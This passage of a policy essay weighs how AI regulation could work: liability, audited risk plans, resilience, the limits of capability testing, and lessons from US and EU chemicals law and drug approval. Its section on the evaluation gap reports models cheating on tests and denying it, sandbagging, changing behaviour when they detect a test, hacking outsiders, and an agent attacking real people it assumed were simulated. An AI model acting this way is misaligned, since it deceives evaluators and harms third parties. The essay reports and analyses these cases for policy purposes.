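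Leicht objects that strict liability encourages care only if a developer can reduce the risk, and that nobody can predict in detail what an autonomous AI system will do. He adds that a court will not excuse a developer for one injury just because its model has helped many others. So a developer might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm. Supporters of strict liability could reply that a developer that can neither predict nor reduce a serious risk should hesitate to release the model. The objection is stronger for models whose harms are small and whose benefits go mostly to the public, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

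Liability works badly when a firm cannot pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a start-up worth $10 million sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A $1 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying, since the expected damage is $10 million. But the start-up can lose only the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is $100,000, and it will do better financially by skipping the safeguard. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem particularly acute among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and short of money.

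A government could require AI firms to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them and charge the careless ones more. But *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of moral hazard: an insured firm may take less care because somebody else will pay. Insurers also need some idea of how likely losses are. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI trouble seen so far, but the same isn't true of catastrophes. The paper favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, similar to how many countries treat nuclear accidents. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any damage above it.

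Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to compensate. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts account for these harms in smaller cases. If a model caused a modest injury but could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. This would make developers pay for some of the risk while they still can. However, the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and the proposal would not work if no smaller accident came before the disaster.

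### Management-based regulation

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, prefer management-based regulation. Under this method, a government requires firms to find and manage their own risks under outside review but does not tell them which measures to take.

Coglianese and Crum reach this view by considering what regulators would have to do under other kinds of rules. A prescriptive rule specifies how firms must design or use a product, which works if one solution suits everybody. For example, a government might forbid a lending model from using an applicant's race, but the model could still discriminate by postcode. For a general-purpose model, officials would have to foresee thousands of uses and know what to prescribe for each.

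A performance rule sets a result that firms must achieve and lets them choose the means. It suits a model with one job, such as taking orders in a restaurant, because an inspector can count the mistakes. If the restaurant also lets the model answer questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill a customer, and a test of how well it takes orders would not measure that danger. Coglianese and Crum add that liability comes too late to be the only safeguard, though they would keep it alongside other rules.

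In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum set out what a risk plan for AI would contain. The firm would describe the system's purpose and current uses, then identify how it might fail and what harm could follow. It would adopt procedures to reduce those risks, which might include adversarial testing, and monitor the system after release. It would record what it changed and keep the plan up to date. Regulators or independent auditors could inspect the plan and the records behind it.

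Coglianese and Crum illustrate the value of outside review with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. They suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer could have asked for this without understanding the software, although the need for it is easier to see after an accident.

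California's SB 53 is partly a rule of this kind, but it does not require independent audits. Coglianese and Crum think some form of auditing is necessary to stop firms from complying only superficially.

Other industries have used the method for decades. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the points at which food could become contaminated, set a safe limit for each, monitor it and record what they did when something went wrong. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, report that Salmonella then became about 10 to 60 per cent less common, depending on the product. These figures only compare levels before and after the rule, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

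Factories that use toxic chemicals provide better evidence. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 American plants after 14 states had introduced planning requirements. Plants covered by the requirements reduced their toxic releases more than other plants. The plants reported these data themselves, though. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases firms report, depending on whether regulators can check them.

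Compliance has often been poor. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them. Forty-two of those had not fully analysed their hazards, the step on which the rest of the plan depends. Inspectors were present at every plant but could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line the inspector had come to see was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

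A more embarrassing example is BP's 582-page plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which the federal government approved in 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The plan named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, according to an Associated Press analysis quoted in *Don't Try Contacting BP's Wildlife Expert* (Harper's, 2010). According to a press digest from SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, one small subcontractor had written the plans of five oil companies. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

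A deeper problem, according to Coglianese and Lazer, is that the method relies on firms to find hazards an inspector would miss, and these are also the hazards a firm can most easily leave out of its plan. A developer that discovers an expensive flaw in its model could likewise leave it out.

Food regulators could test meat samples for Salmonella, which gave them some evidence of whether the plans were working. AI regulators often lack such evidence. They could count wrong answers or successful scams, but they could not learn much about a very rare catastrophe by counting. The record of management-based regulation is therefore encouraging for common, measurable harms, but less informative about the dangers that most worry supporters of precaution.

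### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, but acknowledge that others expect much faster and more dangerous change. Since neither side can prove its forecast, they recommend policies that would help in many possible futures. Their general aim is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm.

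One reason they give is that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be part of a marketing campaign or an attempt to steal a password, depending on who sends it and what it links to. An email filter can check some of those details, and it works whether a person or any model wrote the message. Money spent on better filters would not be wasted if AI progress stopped.

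They make a similar case for securing software, reporting incidents and building technical expertise in government. To choose among these measures, officials need to know where society is vulnerable, and they can often learn that without studying AI. For example, a hospital that can't treat patients without its computers should have a backup, whether an attack might come from a person or an AI system.

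Narayanan and Kapoor are much more doubtful about nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful models. They think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

Supporting resilience is much easier than agreeing that it is enough. Society can recover from a wave of scams, but defences against an engineered pandemic are slow and costly to build, and may fail. Better email filters would do little to stop an AI system that could evade human control. A government that chose resilience without restrictions would be betting that such dangers are remote or that it would have time to respond, so this part of the essay does depend on a forecast. The government could instead strengthen its defences and restrict a few models, although Narayanan and Kapoor would warn that the restrictions might weaken the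 defences.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model, and two months later outside researchers discover that it is very good at finding flaws in software, an ability the company had not tested for. Hospitals use one of the flawed programs to share patients' records, and a criminal might use the model to break in. The table shows who would have to act under each approach.

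| Approach | Who must act | When | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Police and prosecutors | After a break-in | Who broke in |
| Liability | The hospital, then a court | Perhaps years after a break-in | That the model helped to cause it and, for negligence, that the developer was careless |
| Management-based regulation | The developer, with auditors checking | Before release, and again when the skill comes to light | How the model could do harm, and whether the plan deals with it |
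| Resilience | Hospitals and their software suppliers | Before release if possible, and within days of the discovery | Where their own systems are weak |

Prosecutors can do little between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. A legislature could hardly ban the use of AI to find such flaws, because the engineers who repair them have to look for them too.

Liability could have an effect sooner than the table suggests. Before the researchers published their discovery, the developer could argue that nobody had foreseen the danger. Afterwards that argument would be much harder to make, so the developer would have a reason to monitor users and restrict access straight away. The hospital would still have to prove that the criminal used this model. The developer's logs might contain the evidence, but not if the criminal had downloaded the model and run it on a private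 computer.

A good risk plan would have included a test for hacking ability, particularly after Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the developer had overlooked the danger, as the meat plants with incomplete hazard analyses did, the plan could help by specifying who watches for unexpected skills and who may restrict the model. An if-then commitment would also specify in advance what the developer must do.

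The hospital would be safest if it could install fixes quickly and had kept copies of its records offline. But its suppliers might not be able to fix flaws as fast as the model finds them. If the developer had known in time that the model could find these flaws, it could have let the suppliers use the model before the public did.

### Acting late and relying on the firm

Critics can object that these rules either respond after the fact or depend on what the firm understands. Prosecutors and courts usually act after somebody has been hurt. A risk plan can deal only with dangers that the developer or a reviewer has thought of, and frontier developers cannot fully explain their own models. Resilience can be built early, but much of it limits the damage from an attack instead of preventing one. The company that profits from a model would still decide whether to release it.

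The best reply is that a penalty can change what a company does long before anyone has to pay it, and that these rules work better together. A risk plan gives a court a record of what the developer knew. Audits make it harder for the developer to keep that record vague, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act on what it knows. Good defences limit the remaining damage, so the company can afford to pay for more of it. A regulator who wanted to intervene earlier would also have to know what to forbid, and in the flaw-finding example nobody knew that until two months after release.

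This reply is convincing for scams, bad advice and most break-ins, because small cases usually come first and companies and courts can learn from them before large ones occur. It is much less convincing if the first case could be a catastrophe, because preventing it would require somebody to find the dangerous capability before the developer released the model.

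## Whether an AI system's capabilities can be fully known

Developers and governments look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, which are tests meant to show whether a model can do a given thing. No set of these tests, however good, could produce a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do.

This is partly because people can ask a model so many things. Models read text in pieces, each about a word or part of a word, and a typical model's vocabulary has around 100,000 pieces. That allows about 10^500 different requests of 100 pieces. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, and Stanovsky and colleagues showed that small changes in wording can matter.

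A deeper obstacle is that a system's capabilities depend partly on the tools, extra training and other software that people may add after it is tested. A complete list would have to cover things nobody has built yet, so waiting for one would delay regulation forever. Few people ask for a complete list before regulating, though, and most regulatory decisions need much less.

### How a capability evaluation works

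Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break into hospital networks. Testers build an isolated imitation of such a network, leave some realistic flaws in it and put a file where only an intruder could read it. They give the model instructions and tools, such as a way to run commands. They add software called scaffolding, which returns the result of each step so that the model can plan the next. After a fixed time, they check whether the model has obtained the file. They repeat the exercise many times and compare the success rate with a threshold or with human experts' results.

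If a model being tested obtains a target file from a secured network, it can break into that network, and testers can accept this result without a theory of how neural networks work. If it doesn't obtain the file, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it. An attacker may have better tools and more time.

The number of attempts a test allows can greatly affect whether it reveals a skill. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a test that allows ten attempts has only about an 18 per cent chance of revealing the skill. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 98 per cent.

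A pass needs checking too, because the model may have seen the answer in training or found a loophole in the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on computer-security tasks and that all five cheated. Most of them did not admit it when asked. A model that cheats has not shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, although it may have shown a different one. For example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, reportedly for help with an evaluation, which is good evidence that they can hack.

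### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model's average score is not much use to a criminal who needs only one working attack and can throw the failures away. It is also not much use to a hospital that needs the model to read every prescription correctly.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured both kinds of success. They wrote simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right without a calculator or the internet. They then wrote three variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the task equally hard. The finished test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four.

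Each of 18 models attempted every question six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues calculated a model's chance of getting at least one answer right in 16 attempts at a family, four at each question. They call this the model's ceiling. Its floor is the chance of getting all 16 right. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
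|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent on the last measure. Much of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random would manage that only about 85 per cent of the time. The test is also deliberately hard, since it uses only questions that some model had already failed, so it doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions that made it into the final test, individual people were right 91 per cent of the time, less than the best models scored on a single try.

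The pattern of mistakes should worry a regulator more. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with just one of them and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. The other three questions together produced only 11 failures. A tester who had used only those three would have thought the models could do the task.

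People's sense of which tasks are hard cannot replace testing an AI model. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do best on the types that people found hardest. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects. So an official who sees a model handle a case that people find difficult cannot assume that it will handle one they find easy.

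### What testers fail to draw out

A model can also fail because the testers did not get its best performance, a problem that researchers call weak elicitation. For example, Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning before each answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8 per cent of cases with no reasoning and in 45 per cent at the high setting.

The effect also depends on the skill. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon down from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but its vision score fell only from 69.9 to 66.8. A regulator who saved money by testing at the low setting would have badly underestimated the model's ability in mathematics and rule-following but got its vision about right. Some other models hardly changed, so there is no standard correction.

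Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which a group attacks a model to find its weaknesses, also depend on who is in the group, what instructions they have, how many rounds they try and which tools the model can use. They warn that the risk is not necessarily low just because a red team finds none, particularly when the team had little time or access.

Even an excellent test describes a model only as it was when tested. Developers and users keep adding tools, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of models that can search or run code, which are becoming more useful for parts of biological design. A test of the same model without those tools would miss this. More training can also change a model, as the MIT experiment on removing safeguards showed. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can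 retest it after each change, but once people have downloaded the model, nobody can be sure of testing every version.

People also combine abilities in ways that testers may not have tried. For example, a user can divide a job between several models, or between a model and an ordinary program, and testing a single model will not show what the combination can do.

One kind of evidence that a model lacks a capability doesn't depend on a failed test. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have kept models from acquiring some dangerous knowledge, including about biological threats, by removing it from the training data. If a developer can show that a model wasn't trained on the relevant material, there is reason to think it lacks the knowledge, even if nobody has tried every way of asking. But the model might still infer some of it, and a user could supply the rest through a search tool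 or further training.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Many evaluations use benchmarks, which become less useful as models improve. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. If the questions leak into the training data, a problem called contamination, a model may answer correctly from memorization without having the skill being tested.

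*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) combines both problems in one formula, which gives a question's power to distinguish between models as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is largest when the two are equal. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. A question far below the models' level therefore does little to distinguish between them, and a completely leaked question does nothing, however hard it is. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction.

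Esposito and Zhang conclude that useful questions will get increasingly expensive because only a few experts can write them. They also expect private firms to spend too little on them, since a good benchmark benefits many people who don't pay for it. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a platform for such experts, which stands to gain if people accept the argument. The formula is also an assumption, and *Humanity's First Exam* is a partial exception to it. Its questions are easy, but models' scores differ widely when a model has to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues still follow Esposito and Zhang's recommendation to explain the procedure openly and keep most questions secret, and have published 112 of their 544 questions.

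A new and secret benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review which found that only 53 per cent of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16 per cent reported margins of error or statistical tests when comparing models. It also cites a study which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated.

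Zhu's own study tests whether four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of several tools in sequence measure anything distinct from general skill at tests. He used 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular setting) that had scores on these four benchmarks and eight others. In one analysis, he looked for a pattern that the four shared with each other but not with the rest, and found none. In another, he hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. Describing each model by several abilities predicted the hidden scores slightly better than using a single general score. However, the same was true of benchmarks unrelated to professional work, and the advantage reversed under a different family of prediction methods.

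A company that cites a high score for "professional work" may therefore be showing little more than that its model is good in general. Scores on the 12 benchmarks rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.79, so a regulator can use a few sound tests to estimate a new model's general ability, but not to tell whether it has reached a particular level of ability in hacking or biology.

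### The gap between tests and ordinary use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. They say it arises because many benchmarks don't measure the skill they are supposed to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail. They cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Doctors make such mistakes too, so an official would need to know how often the models make them, which the benchmark scores would not have shown.

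A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that in experiments some models have underperformed in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models almost never recognised tests until recently, but nearly caught up with American ones within a few months.

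A model that identifies a situation as a possible test does not necessarily behave differently, and when it does, it may do better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. They found that all six did worse in the tests. Recognizing a test did not by itself make a significant difference to the models' results, but their interpretation of what it was testing did.

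A small experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a test of its behaviour, and the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. If results like these hold up, a regulator can't lower every safety score by a fixed amount, because the error differs between models and may even make a model look worse than it is.

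Making the tests more realistic could reveal more, but it can also be dangerous. In a hacking test in July 2026, AISI gave AI agents access to the internet, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its work by the start of October. A more isolated test would have been safer, but would have shown less about what an attacker could do.

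The agent in that case, Claude Mythos 5, had tried to attack outsiders through their software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

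### How regulators license drugs and aircraft

Regulators in other fields also decide without complete knowledge. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. (After n cases without an event, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n.) Regulators may approve the drug anyway, for a named condition and dose, and then collect reports of side effects from the much larger number of people who take it.

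The same calculation works for AI when the use is well defined. If testers draw 3,000 requests at random from those a hospital's doctors make, and the model gives no dangerous answers, then dangerous answers are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000 for that hospital. This may be good enough if the model drafts letters that a doctor checks. For a public chatbot that answers a billion requests, the same rate would allow a million dangerous answers, and the estimate might not hold because the requests would differ from those in the sample.

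Aviation engineers use calculation to estimate risks too small to measure in tests. American and European regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that by flying one aircraft, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures would combine. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Pilots must also stay within the speeds and loads that the engineers have assessed.

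AI developers use layers of safeguards for a similar reason, but multiplying their failure rates gives a much less reliable estimate. Even in aviation, the calculation fails if one fault can disable both systems, so engineers go to great lengths to prevent that. AI models share faults that nobody designed. Fifteen of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested had trouble with the same spatial question, although they came from three different companies. If one of those models had checked another's work, it would often have approved the mistake. Aircraft also have limits on speed and load, but there are no agreed equivalents for a model that people can use for anything. And unlike bad weather, attackers deliberately look for a request that gets past every layer.

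Some AI developers have borrowed the safety case from these industries. Bengio and colleagues define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, such as what the developer left out of the training data or how quickly it can withdraw the model. It is feasible because it covers only a particular context. It is reasonable to ask for a safety case for a hospital's letter-writing tool, but one for every possible use of the underlying model would run into the same problem as a complete list of its capabilities.

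### Whether interpretability could supply a theory

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its answers, might eventually provide the theory that Stanovsky and colleagues say safety tests lack. If researchers could identify a model's abilities by examining those numbers, they would depend less on choosing the right test questions.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing interpretability techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them. By November, Anthropic was nonetheless using such tools in its pre-release audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed records of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had internally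 treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked this to a specific choice the model had made. In this audit, 43 per cent of the records scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

This is real progress, because the tools can detect a suspicion that the model never puts into words. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An official who read the figure would know that the test results were less trustworthy than they looked, but not whether the model was safer or more dangerous than the results suggested. A theory of the kind Stanovsky and colleagues want would have to predict how a model will respond to requests nobody has tried, which is far more than detecting one state of mind in past records.

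Even partial success could help a great deal. Capability evaluation is weakest at interpreting failed tests, and a tool that reliably showed when a model was deliberately performing below its ability would make those failures far more informative. It would help less with tools and training that people add later, because even a perfect account of a network may no longer apply once someone changes it.

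### Which decisions can rest on partial knowledge

Tests are good enough for rules that apply when a model shows a specified capability. If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, officials have the evidence they need to require tighter access or better security. Testers will often find less than a determined attacker would, so the rules should take effect at a weaker performance than the one officials fear. It also makes sense to repeat the tests when the developer adds tools or training.

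Tests can also support approval for a defined use, such as summarising medical records in hospitals. Officials would need an error rate from a sample of real cases and some idea of how serious the errors are. They would want to know the system's worst performance as well as its average. They would also want reports of mistakes after approval, because both the model and its use will change.

Rough measures of ability are enough to decide which models to examine more closely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and a body with that much experience can tell when a new model's abilities are unusual. If it is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary or late inspection.

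The hardest decision is whether to let a developer release a powerful model for anyone to download. It depends on whether the model lacks a dangerous capability, which is the kind of thing testing is worst at showing. Testers can say at most that a skilled team with certain tools could not draw the capability out in a certain number of weeks. That may be enough to justify a cautious release of a model that stays on the developer's own servers, since the developer can watch how people use it and withdraw it. But if the model can be downloaded, attackers can add their own tools and training and try for as long as they like.

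## Whether waiting produces the missing evidence: the record of earlier technologies

A government that waits for evidence about a technology depends on somebody to collect it. Americans used many industrial chemicals and medicines for decades without learning which were dangerous or useless, because the makers seldom had to check. John Cochrane writes that "there has always been time to learn", but in these cases having time was not enough.

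Legislators have given different answers to the question of whether a company may sell something nobody has tested.

| Law | If nobody has tested the product | Who must make the next move |
|---|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | The company may usually sell it | The regulator, which has to justify any demand for tests |
| REACH, the EU's chemicals law (2006) | The company may not sell more than small amounts | The company, which has to supply safety data |
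| US drug law (1938 and 1962) | The company may not sell it | The company, which has to show that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works |

### Industrial chemicals in the United States

About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing them under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1979, and companies could go on selling nearly all of them untested. Twenty-six years later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000, reviewed roughly 2 per cent and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

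Before the EPA could require tests of a chemical, it had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and much of it reached people or the environment. It also had to show that the existing data were inadequate. In *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*, the chemicals lawyers Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) point out that a finding of risk often required "the very information the agency sought to collect".

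The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to tell the EPA immediately if a test showed a substantial risk. In 1998 the EPA checked what public data existed on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of more than a million pounds a year. It found that 43 per cent had no data on any of six basic measures of toxicity and behaviour in the environment, and only 7 per cent had data on all six.

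The essay *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* warned that restrictions on a technology can keep lawmakers ignorant of it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the lack of restrictions also kept lawmakers ignorant.

The EPA did better with new chemicals. Companies had to notify it 90 days before starting production. They didn't have to run tests, but the agency could estimate a chemical's toxicity from others with a similar structure. By 2005 it had taken some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. In over 1,600 of those cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes because the EPA had asked for tests and the company doubted that sales would cover the cost. Some of the abandoned chemicals were probably harmless, or safer than those already on sale, so demanding data has drawbacks too.

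Even good evidence of harm did not always lead to a rule. In 1989, decades after doctors learned that asbestos causes cancer, the EPA ordered a phase-out of most uses of it. A federal appeals court threw out the ban in 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos was hazardous but held that the agency had not properly considered milder measures, such as labels. The EPA had the evidence of harm that people usually ask for, but it lost because it lacked evidence about the alternatives. GAO noted in 2009 that the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos.

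Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, and a lack of information about a new chemical is now reason enough to restrict it. By spring 2026 the agency had finished rules on ten existing chemicals and had 42 more at some stage of review, according to Marrapese and colleagues. That is a big improvement on the previous 40 years, in which they count only one final, enforceable rule. (They use a stricter definition than GAO.)

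The new system is still slow. The law requires the EPA to have at least 20 existing chemicals under evaluation at any time. If each evaluation took three years and the agency did only the minimum, it would need over 9,000 years to evaluate the original 62,000. Most of those chemicals don't need a full evaluation, and many are no longer sold, but the calculation shows why a regulator cannot do all the research itself. Reviews of new chemicals have also been slow. Congress now requires a safety review of every new chemical but kept the 90-day deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) explains. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically met that deadline less than 10 per cent of the time.

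Courts still require a lot of evidence from the EPA. One vacated a 2022 order to test a single chemical because the agency had relied partly on material it had not made public, JD Supra reports. In September 2026 another struck down one of the ten finished rules, on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. The judges held that "substantial evidence" did not support the agency's analysis, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026). A new ban on several uses of asbestos, issued in 2024, has survived in court. Chemical companies' associations challenged it as too strict and health groups as too weak. In November the same court dismissed both challenges because none of the challengers had shown that they had standing to sue, as *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026)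 explains.

Requiring unnecessary tests of a chemical does much less harm than wrongly banning it, but the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) originally set a high legal standard for both. As a result, the EPA lacked the data it needed for a ban.

### Industrial chemicals in Europe

In 2006 the EU adopted REACH, a chemicals regulation that includes an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year has to register it and supply information on its properties, and larger amounts require more tests. The requirement also covered chemicals already on sale, but their makers had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to comply, with the earliest deadline for the largest volumes and some of the most dangerous substances.

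By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. The EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 in a similar or longer time, so requiring companies to register substances almost certainly produces more data than leaving the regulator to order tests.

The European Chemicals Agency's latest general report still lists the availability and quality of data among the law's problems, and adds that companies are slow to update their registrations (SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026)). In 2025 the agency carried out 214 checks on registrations and sent 208 requests for more information, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The agency doesn't check at random, so the typical registration may be better than the ones it checked. It judged 70 per cent of the replies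 it received that year to be sufficient.

A company that needs data to sell a chemical will supply something, but it has little reason to make the data good. Officials have to check the data and decide what to do about the results, because REACH shifts the burden of providing data more than the burden of justifying a ban. To restrict a registered chemical, the authorities usually still have to show that its risk is unacceptable. Ranger (2026) reports in *EU REACH regulation* that the European Commission had planned a major revision of the law but put it on hold, saying that industry needed certainty.

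REACH also benefits from agreed standard tests, which AI regulators mostly lack. Toxicologists had settled on tests for things like skin irritation and genetic damage before the law took effect, so legislators could list the ones they wanted. A similar law for AI would produce test results, but for some of the most serious risks nobody has agreed which results would show that a model is safe.

### Medicines

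In 1937 the American company Massengill dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, to sell it as a liquid. The company checked the liquid's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because Massengill had labelled the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

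Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a set period, the company could start selling the drug.

This law helped limit the harm from thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. From 1957, doctors in West Germany and then dozens of other countries gave the drug to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, was not satisfied with the safety data and repeatedly asked the American company seeking approval for more. The delay kept thalidomide off the US market, although the company gave samples to doctors and a small number of American babies were affected.

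The scandal led Congress to tighten the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Requiring proof that drugs worked was an odd response to thalidomide, which was a failure of safety, but it exposed how little was known about the drugs already on sale. The FDA had experts review some 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and eventually classed about 1,050 as ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for over 20 years, but their experience had not shown whether the drugs worked, because many patients get better anyway and a doctor without a comparison group cannot tell why.

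Drug law supports the case for making companies produce evidence early, but it also provides the best evidence of the drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. That number had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law probably does not explain the whole decline.

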